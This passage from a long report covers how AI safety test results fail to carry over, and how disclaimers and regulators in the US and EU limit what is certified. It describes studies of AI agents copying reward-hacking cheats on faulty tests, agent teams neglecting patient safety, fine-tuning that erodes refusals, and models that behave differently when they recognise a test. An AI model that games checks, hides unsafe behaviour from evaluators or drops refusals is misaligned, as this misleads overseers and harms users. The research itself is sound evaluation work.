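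The loss under map-reduce came at least partly from the test format. Three of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the model treated the parts as open questions. In a separate comparison of matched questions, scores on the open-ended versions were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 higher for truthfulness and 19.6 higher for sycophancy. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. Still, a product that loses part of the user's question is faulty, even if the model's tendencies haven't changed.

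Large changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on resisting sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher, while the average for all the models rose by only 0.4 points. That average would not help a school that wanted its tutor to correct confident pupils.

How a scaffold's parts share information also matters. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) kept all of a product's safeguards but withheld earlier evidence from its final output check. The check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

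### New users

Whereas the scaffold experiments changed the model's answers, Kempermann and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed what the judge knew about the user. The average rating fell from about 5 out of 7 to about 3 when the judge learned that the user was highly vulnerable.

The uninformed rating was a better guide for less vulnerable users. It carried over to users with low vulnerability, who were the least likely to come to harm. The informed judge gave 5 or 6 for these users, so the uninformed rating was accurate or slightly cautious. For users with medium vulnerability, ratings of financial advice hardly changed, but ratings of health advice fell by about a point.

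The researchers also tested whether vulnerable people could get safer answers by describing their circumstances. They listed 14 facts about a user, such as income and debt. Professionals ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and other participants ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. The researchers then added one, three or five facts to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the uninformed rating.

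The choice of ranking made little difference because the two rankings shared most of their top five facts, averaging 4.5 on health topics and 3.75 on financial topics. Poor choices about what to disclose therefore don't explain the remaining gap. The models may not have adapted their advice enough, or five facts may have been too few. The study also didn't cover long conversations, in which real users might reveal more.

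The ratings for highly vulnerable users fell for all three models and both kinds of advice. But one language model judged every answer, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. The judge may lower its rating whenever it receives a description of someone in difficulty, whether or not the advice is bad for that person. A panel of doctors and financial advisers could check this by rating a sample of the same answers.

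### Models working in teams

A model may also behave differently when it works with copies of itself. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. They tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program would have to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal. At $4,000 each, that would bring the average cost to at least $1,080.

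Programs built by teams running on Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. In a group of 28 sepsis patients, the teams' programs would miss 16 or 17 more. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

In another task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer who had tested Mythos Preview only on the recommender would have had no warning of its result on sepsis.

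Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, to notice missed cases, or to repair a problem they had noticed. Averaged across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the recommender.

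The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. All the models came from one company, and the researchers chose the tasks because earlier work had found gaps there, so the size of the gaps may not be typical.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from their teammates. The agents received programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty and always failed correct code. They were told not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking those instructions. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered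 the plan for each in advance.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier code. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

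The wording of the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. Single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, agents in teams with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. A developer could add such a sentence to a system prompt without thinking of it as a safety change.

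The effect depended largely on the agent's current context. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. The model's weights never changed, so a test result could become unreliable partway through a job and reliable again after a restart.

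Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The experiments show that cheating can spread in this setting, but not how often it starts in real teams.

### Changed weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on examples of a particular task. This changes the weights, so a certificate for the old weights no longer applies, but a company might still expect a model fine-tuned on harmless examples to keep refusing harmful requests.

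Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested 138 versions of eight models that had been fine-tuned on harmless data. The data came from three collections of instructions with answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), a set of maths problems (GSM8K) and a set of medical questions (MedQA). Each version then received 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether it complied. In 84 of the 138 versions, the compliance rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than in the original model.

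The kind of training data strongly affected how often models complied with harmful requests. For seven of the models, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, making 21 versions with each dataset. Alpaca raised compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 versions, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The medical questions never raised it that much, and the maths problems did so in only one model, OLMo-2-13B. Training all the weights of two models on the instruction collections was more damaging, and those versions complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

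Llama-3.1-8B, for example, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It answered with a plan after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems.

Chance also affected the results. When the researchers repeated the same training with a different random starting point, compliance typically varied by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some repeats crossed the 10-point line and others did not. Testing one fine-tuned version is therefore not enough to certify another trained the same way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, had already recommended repeating both the fine-tuning and the tests.

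Other groups have found similar damage, though not always from the same data. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often made attacks more successful across five model families and four tasks. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Cao and colleagues found that the same model kept its refusals after GSM8K training. Different training settings or safety tests could explain the conflict, but a developer still can't assume that training on maths problems is safe.

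Medical fine-tuning matters most for the nurses' assistant, and the evidence on it is mixed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with two medical versions of it on high-risk medical questions. The original scored 1.6 on a measure of unsafe answers, one medical version scored 4.8, and the other, UltraMedical, scored 61.2.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), by contrast, reports that safety consistently improved in UltraMedical but fell in three other medical models. The two studies may not have tested the same UltraMedical weights, and instructions for a robot differ from written medical questions. Because the results disagree, a hospital has good reason to test its own fine-tuned version on the requests it expects rather than rely on a training recipe's reputation.

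### Tests that a model can recognise

A test can mislead when a model behaves differently in tests and in use, even if nobody changes the weights or the scaffold. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how large the resulting error could be in a black-box evaluation, where the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

Srivastava considers models with "latent context conditioning". Such a model f computes a hidden yes-or-no variable z from each input x, and its output depends on both:

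f(x) = g(x, z(x)), where z(x) is 0 or 1.

An input is a trigger if z(x) = 1. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs, but at least a larger share δ of inputs in use. On all other inputs, the model behaves exactly like a safe model.

The hidden variable could stand for "this is not a test", but the definition doesn't require intent to deceive. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region.

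Suppose a tester draws m random inputs from the test set and uses the results to estimate the average harm in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let L be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that a test contains no triggers if each test input has probability exactly ε of being one. The safe and unsafe models give the same results on such a test, but their average harm in use differs by at least δL. Any single estimate of that harm must therefore be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of the models. The proven bound is a little looser than the one this reasoning would give.

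For example, suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and half of the inputs in use, and that triggers always cause harm and other inputs never do. After 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. This means the tester's estimate for at least one of the two models will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average. If triggers made up one in 1,000 test inputs, the tester would need 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing one, consistent with the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of prompts.

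More testing helps only if some of the tests contain triggers. If a model recognises every test, ε is zero and the bound remains δL/4 however many tests the developer runs.

Testers often choose their next question based on earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help in the worst case, because the triggers can be scattered so that every question has the same small chance of hitting one. The guaranteed error is much smaller, however, at (εL/4)(1 − mε), because triggers scattered this way are on average as rare in use as in testing.

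These results rest on the strong assumptions that the unsafe model imitates the safe one perfectly on every input that isn't a trigger and that the tester has no examples from actual use. A real unsafe model may behave detectably differently on other inputs, or misjudge whether it is being tested. In one incident described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real network for a simulation. An unsafe model that made the opposite mistake, treating a test as real use, would misbehave where the tester could see it.

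Srivastava also says that the worst-case models don't show what typical trained models are like. The bound therefore identifies a danger that black-box tests alone can't rule out, but it doesn't measure how common that danger is. A developer can reduce the problem by testing with records of real use, watching the product after release, or examining the model's internal activity.

### Traits and rankings that stay stable

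Some results held when researchers changed the test conditions. In Gringras's study, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average with every scaffold among the five models that had scores on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the next model was 11.8 points when the models answered directly but only 1.8 under map-reduce. The order of the other four was less stable, with Llama 4 moving from last place to second. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6 and recommends that an independent team repeat the study with software built using a different model.

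*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether different scaffolds rank models in the same order on tests of ability. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the estimate was 0.852 (range 0.631 to 0.947) for the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard but 0.151 (range 0.004 to 0.577) for OnlineMind2Web. Rankings can therefore be quite stable across scaffolds on one benchmark and nearly useless on another, and a buyer would need to know how stable they are on a given safety benchmark. For an overall safety score, Gringras estimated a reliability of 0.251, but the range of 0 to 0.879 is too wide to show whether safety rankings are stable.

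The clearest case of stable behaviour comes from Vaid's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which its record contained an accepted cheat. If the cases were independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be about 3.5%. But most of Vaid's conditions used 14 problems repeated six times each, so there may be only 14 independent results, which would raise the bound to about 19%.

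This resistance may not extend to other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cao and colleagues found that the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests was more stable. They trained a simple detector to separate the two using each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the detector scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.87% of the time in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

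The versions that refused less differed just before the answer began, when their internal signal for harmful requests was closer to the signal for harmless ones. Fine-tuning had preserved the information needed to recognise harm but weakened its connection with refusal. A detector can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so testing the detector could not replace testing the answers.

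### Which changes break results most often

One rough way to compare these studies is to check whether safety fell by at least 10 percentage points, though they measure different kinds of safety.

| What changed | How often safety fell by at least 10 points | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through harmless fine-tuning | 84 of 138 versions (Cao and colleagues) | Models with no more than 32 billion weights |
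| One agent replaced by a team | 7 of 10 combinations of model and software task (Srinivasan and colleagues) | One company's models, on tasks with known gaps |
| Scaffold | 2 of 18 combinations of model and scaffold (Gringras) | Averages over four benchmarks, which hide larger changes on each |

The evidence that safety results fail to carry over is strongest for fine-tuning, because several groups found that it weakened safety in different models and with different tests. However, the proportion in the table depends heavily on the choice of data, and would have been lower if Cao and colleagues had used more sets of maths or medical questions.

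Safety results failed to carry over about as often when a team of agents replaced a single agent, and Vaid's experiments produced even larger changes in behaviour. But this evidence covers fewer kinds of work, and the researchers designed the tasks to put the rules or goals under pressure. New scaffolds usually changed average scores only slightly, but the exceptions were large enough that a buyer who depends on one property, such as resistance to sycophancy, should still test it in the finished product.

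The evidence about users is weaker because it comes from one exploratory study that used an AI judge, though a large effect on vulnerable people is plausible. Srivastava's proof shows how large the error from test recognition could be, but not how often it occurs. On present evidence, a buyer with a limited budget should prioritize repeating the safety tests after any fine-tuning and before replacing a single agent with a team.

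## Whether an intended-use statement can limit what was certified

Repeating safety tests costs money, so a developer may prefer to keep an old result and limit what it covers. Developers usually do this with an intended-use statement, which describes what a product is for and often what it is not for. The company that sells the homework tutor might write that the tutor is for schoolwork and not for medical advice, so a wrong drug dose would seem to fall outside any certificate. But if the company knows that thousands of parents ask the tutor about doses, it is less clear that the statement can exclude those answers.

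### From model cards to usage policies

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. The developer uses it to report test results and list intended and out-of-scope uses. Hugging Face later adopted the format for the models it hosts.

Companies that sell access to large models now publish longer system cards, which are mostly about tests, and usage policies, which list what customers may not do. A developer can report in the system card that nobody has tested a model on drug doses, and can forbid customers from asking for them in the usage policy. Product announcements can also contain intended-use statements. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a new health section of the company's chatbot as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

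Intended-use statements are often missing when a developer publishes a model's weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a model card for 498 and safety-specific fields for 376, but a usage policy for only 106 (21.2%). They didn't count Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would nearly double the share, though many people who download Qwen may never see it.

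Even a visible policy may have little legal force. About 61% of the models had permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and redistribute the weights. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence is incompatible with a ban on particular uses and often overrides one. They add that US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless users had notice of them. A company could therefore have a legal right to use a model in ways the developer's policy forbids.

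Chae and colleagues also criticise warnings such as "may generate harmful content", which don't specify what the developer tested or when the model failed. Such a warning can't narrow a certificate, because it doesn't exclude any use. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that names the earlier models that influenced a model, describes its safety training and reports its behaviour under realistic misuse. The card would come with a standard usage policy, which would be easier to enforce because the licence would include it.

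This would help an honest buyer, who could see the limits and would have agreed to them. It would do less to stop people who ignore the licence, since the weights produce the same answers for them. Chae and colleagues accept that violations are hard to detect, and suggest that hosting sites remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Their study counted documents rather than harms, and they leave open whether better documents reduce misuse.

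### Whether a disclaimer narrows the certificate

The argument for letting a disclaimer narrow a certificate is that developers should claim only what their tests support. A developer who tested a chatbot only on explaining laboratory results shouldn't claim that it can diagnose disease, and a disclaimer that excludes diagnosis keeps the claim within the evidence. Someone who then uses the chatbot for diagnosis can't complain that the certificate was false, because it never covered that use. On this view, including the disclaimer is more honest than leaving it out.

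The objection is that a disclaimer can exclude most of the harm. Suppose one in ten conversations with a health chatbot seeks a diagnosis, which is outside its stated use. The chatbot gives a harmful answer in 5% of those conversations and in 0.1% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, it would give 50 harmful answers outside its stated use and 9 within it. The certificate's figure of 0.1% would be correct, but about 85% of the harmful answers would come from a use that it excludes. If the company knows this and earns money from those conversations, it seems wrong to let it disclaim responsibility for them.

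Both sides can be right, because what a test supports differs from what a seller should have tested. If a product was tested only on explanations and many people use it for diagnoses, the test still covers only explanations, but the seller may have a duty to test diagnoses, add safeguards or stop that use. A disclaimer therefore limits what the certificate covers, but it doesn't show that the certificate is enough to justify selling the product.

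### Intended use in US device law

Under US law, a product is a medical device if, among other things, it is intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company could easily avoid the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if its own description settled what the product was intended for.

The rule on intended use, which is section 801.4 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, closes that route. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) gives the current text, which defines intended use by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can include:

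- what they say or write, such as claims on labels and in advertisements;
- the product's design or composition; and
- the circumstances of its distribution, including uses that they know about but don't advertise.

The FDA explained its reasons in the Federal Register (2021), citing decades of cases in which sellers had disclaimed the obvious use. In one, a court found that products labelled "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the seller intended them as substitutes for cocaine. In another, people were accused of selling balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The court reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the setting made the purpose clear to buyers without a label.

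What a product can do affects how much its label matters. Honey doesn't cure diseases, so in one case it became a drug only because the seller claimed that it did. But the FDA says a product that does affect the body can be a drug without any such claim. A chatbot that can assess symptoms is more like the laughing gas than the honey, though the FDA was not writing about chatbots. The agency also says that a device's name alone, such as "CardioCalm", could be evidence of an intended use involving the heart.

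Some lawyers think the maker's words matter more than this suggests. A writer in The National Law Review, discussing an older wording of the rule, says that courts have nearly always determined intended use from promotional claims, except in a few cases with unusual facts. The FDA replies to similar arguments that few courts, if any, have refused to consider evidence because it wasn't promotional. Both statements can be true, since most sellers make claims and a court that has them may need no other evidence. In a 2000 tobacco case, the Supreme Court left open whether only claims count, although four dissenting justices rejected that view.

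Doctors often use approved devices for unapproved purposes. Under the rule, a company's knowledge that health care providers do this does not by itself give the device a new intended use. The Federal Register notice limits this protection to products already legally on the market for at least one medical use. Even then, the company's knowledge can count against it alongside other evidence.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

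OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, then ask about test results, diet, exercise or an upcoming appointment. According to OpenAI, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The product's disclaimer excludes diagnosis, but if 1% of those people wanted one, that would be 2.3 million people a week. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* reports that the marketing also showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms, which is close to asking for treatment.

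Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that the disclaimer doesn't keep the product outside the FDA's authority. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. The FDA may infer a product's intended use from its design and from how customers actually use it.
2. People will predictably use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor.
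3. If the product has no safeguards to stop them, that absence is a feature of its design.
4. So its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, whatever OpenAI says.
5. So it is a medical device, and the FDA should regulate it as one.

The first step is a fair account of the rule. The rule's protection for companies would probably not help OpenAI, because most of the users in question are patients and OpenAI doesn't offer the product as a medical device. The third step is weaker, because Martin and Peile point out only that the advertisements don't mention safeguards against misuse, which doesn't show that the product has none. The fourth step also treats evidence as decisive when the rule only allows it to be considered. A company can foresee a use, and even fail to prevent it, without intending it.

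Blocking all questions about symptoms would also be dangerous. Someone who describes crushing chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance, and could die if a chatbot replied only that it doesn't give diagnoses. OpenAI says more than 260 doctors helped shape the product's answers, including how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. Judging urgency requires some consideration of what might be wrong, so the boundary between support and diagnosis is hard to enforce and may not be worth enforcing strictly.

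The company's evaluation crosses the same boundary. OpenAI tests the underlying model with HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors to reward safe, clear answers that refer people for care when they need it, so a good score is relevant to some conversations about symptoms. But the score doesn't measure how often the product would miss a cancer. An FDA ruling that diagnosis is an intended use would change what OpenAI has to prove, but not the evidence it already has.

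### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies more heavily on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. It defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. The definition applies to systems rather than to weights alone. The European Commission explains that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

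The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use. High-risk systems include those for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and the rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

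These rules leave a gap because they require providers to assess misuse only for high-risk systems, and a system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. A provider could describe a general chatbot as a writing aid, exclude hiring in its terms of service, and so avoid having to assess what happens when managers use it to sort job applicants.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would set conditions on when a provider can exclude high-risk uses from a system's intended purpose. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass ...". This applies especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough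 if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

The text is still a draft. The European Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, ahead of formal adoption. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

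The law firm DLA Piper (2026) instead says that the user of a general-purpose tool defines its intended purpose by choosing what to do with it. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which names the provider. It fits better with another part of the Act, under which a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can take on a provider's obligations. So a firm that turns a writing aid into a tool for ranking applicants may be responsible for that use. Similarly, under the US rule, a distributor who intends a product for a new use must label it for that use.

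Large AI companies object that paragraph 12 would make almost every general-purpose system high-risk, because such a system can do nearly anything. Abel Dantas, who sits on the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, replies in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that ability alone doesn't make a system high-risk. He says a provider can keep its system out of the category by genuinely excluding high-risk uses, and points out that companies already train their models to refuse to help with weapons.

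That reply is right about the text but too optimistic about the engineering. A request for bomb-making instructions is usually recognisable. But a request to summarise ten CVs may come from a manager choosing whom to interview or from a careers adviser preparing a class, and as with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing e-mails, the model may not have the information to tell which. A provider could block explicit requests to rank applicants, but a determined manager could get much the same help from summaries.

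The draft's election examples suggest what might be enough to exclude a use. According to EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), the draft leaves out general-purpose systems that have "sufficient safeguards" against use to influence elections. It also leaves out general recommender systems that happen to recommend political content, even though they may influence opinions. In the EU, then, a known effect doesn't always establish a purpose, and safeguards can exclude a use when a disclaimer alone can't.

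Classification also differs from a judgement of safety. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, having a person involved doesn't stop a system from being classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. But a person who catches most of a system's mistakes can greatly reduce the harm it does, so a certificate has to describe that oversight even when it doesn't affect the legal category.

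Providers still have a reason to write narrow usage policies, because these may spare them some obligations. But a customer who needs an excluded use then has to take on those obligations or buy something else. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* reports that some business customers already examine usage policies when they negotiate licences.

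### What a disclaimer changes on each theory of function

The philosophers discussed earlier didn't write about disclaimers, but their theories differ on what a disclaimer can change. On the etiological account, a disclaimer comes too late to affect the functions a model acquired in training. If doctors' feedback rewarded good advice about symptoms, giving such advice is a function of the weights even if the terms of service exclude it. A product can even acquire an excluded function later, as the chat site did when it kept its medical features because nurses paid for them.

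On Cummins's causal-role account, an intended-use statement matters only if it changes what the product does. When a patient relies on a chatbot's answer to decide whether to see a doctor, the chatbot contributes a diagnosis to the system that patient and chatbot form. A statement the patient never reads doesn't change that contribution, but a filter that blocks the answer does, as does a disclaimer that persuades the patient to call a doctor instead.

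Disclaimers matter most in theories that base function on intention. For Houkes and Vermaas, a product's function depends on a use plan that its designer communicates. A sentence excluding diagnosis is part of that communication, but so are the advertisements and suggested questions. If these encourage people to describe their symptoms and follow the advice, the designer has communicated two conflicting plans, which is close to the situation that paragraph 12 addresses. Users can also share a plan of their own. Following that plan immediately gives the product a deployment function, despite the disclaimer. On Scheele's view, the product also gains a proper function if people come to accept that use as normal.

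The EU's definition is closest to the theories based on intention, because it starts from what the provider communicates. The US rule accepts a wider range of evidence, including the company's claims, which bear on its intentions; the product's design, which bears on its capacities; and the product's record of sales and use, which bears on its history. Other evidence can therefore outweigh a disclaimer more easily under the US rule, at least when all of that evidence suggests the same use.

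In a context-conditional evaluation, a tester can make the disclaimer one of the named conditions. The tester could replace "not for diagnosis" with a statement that the result holds while no more than 1% of conversations in a monthly sample seek a diagnosis. Above that share, the company has to test diagnosis, reduce that use or give up the certificate. With open weights, nobody can take such a sample, so the exclusion remains a request.

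## What regulators approve: the product, the model or both

A tester can write conditions into a certificate, but it usually takes a regulator to enforce them. Regulators also have to decide what to examine. American medical regulators concentrate on the finished product, while some newer rules in the EU and the United States cover the model, whatever products people build on it. The EU also tries to connect its regulation of models with its regulation of products.

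### The finished device

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, covers devices that use AI to generate text, images or other content. The FDA describes this discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Comments closed on 19 October. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

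Under the paper's approach, makers would test the "final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). They could not rely on a test of only the foundation model, the general model on which the device runs.

The amount of evidence would depend on the use as well as the product. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes two scales. One ranks what the software does, from giving general information to acting on its own, and the other ranks the harm that a wrong output could cause. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, even though the software only gives information in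 both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice any less directive. Advice to patients might rank higher than the same advice to clinicians, because patients often can't check it. A dose calculator might therefore need more evidence if the maker sold it to patients rather than nurses.

The FDA doubts that makers can test a representative sample of what people might type into such a device. It suggests assessing devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with an examination followed by observation. The examination could cover ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope and adjusting doses for weight and kidney function. Refusing too often or sending everyone to the emergency department would count against the device. Depending on the risk, the maker might then run the device on past cases, run it alongside real care without showing anyone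 its answers, or conduct a clinical study.

Many device makers will build on another company's model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the model may affect when a device refuses and how it presents its answers, while the maker has little access to information about the model. The FDA therefore asks whether model developers might voluntarily file confidential information, such as known failures in health care and promises to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any device use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

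A developer might also update the model after the FDA has reviewed the device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA wants suggestions for how makers could detect such updates. Innolitics has proposed repeating a performance test every night, which would quickly expose a large change but could miss a rare fault. If an update made the device fail on one question in 1,000, a test of 300 random questions would have about a 26% chance of including a failure, and repeating the same 300 questions every night would hardly improve that chance.

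The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, strongly favours the exchange because a study before release covers only one version of the model and one group of patients, which is a real weakness. But monitoring finds many faults only after they have affected patients, so the exchange makes more sense for devices that assess rashes than for those that detect strokes, where a fault can do more harm.

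### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

The FDA has cleared at least one product that contains a language model. UpDoc, a small health company, announced on 25 June 2026 that its diabetes app was the first cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025.

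The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes prescription software for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings by voice, text or a connected device, and the software tells them how much insulin to take under the clinician's plan. This is narrower than approving a language model to manage insulin, which is the impression the announcement could give.

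Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes a product in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model.

UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Its comparison device was the d-Nav System, an earlier product for insulin instructions. The FDA lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relied on software documentation and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product without dangerous mistakes. It also approved a plan for later changes, which lists new languages and new ways of entering data, among others, but not replacing the language model. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce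 the same dose.

The clearance therefore shows that the FDA will accept a conversational front end on a dose calculator, but it is no evidence that any language model can choose a dose. The model can still affect safety. If a patient says "115" and the model records 150, the algorithm will apply the clinician's plan to the wrong number. Only a test of the whole product, with people speaking to it, would show how often that happens.

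### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI system issue new prescriptions, though only for acne. The company, Nolla Health, operates under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which relaxes certain state rules for 12 months but leaves federal law in force. The agreement covers only the services in the company's proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Its terms expressly rule out treating it as an endorsement or approval of the technology.

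Patients must be at least 18, and the AI handles only topical treatments, such as creams. Nolla's clinicians handle other drugs, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The agreement also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla can therefore limit what the product is for, but it can't use its terms to avoid responsibility for what the product does within those limits, though disclaimers often do both.

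Physicians' review becomes lighter in three stages, as ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports from the company's announcement:

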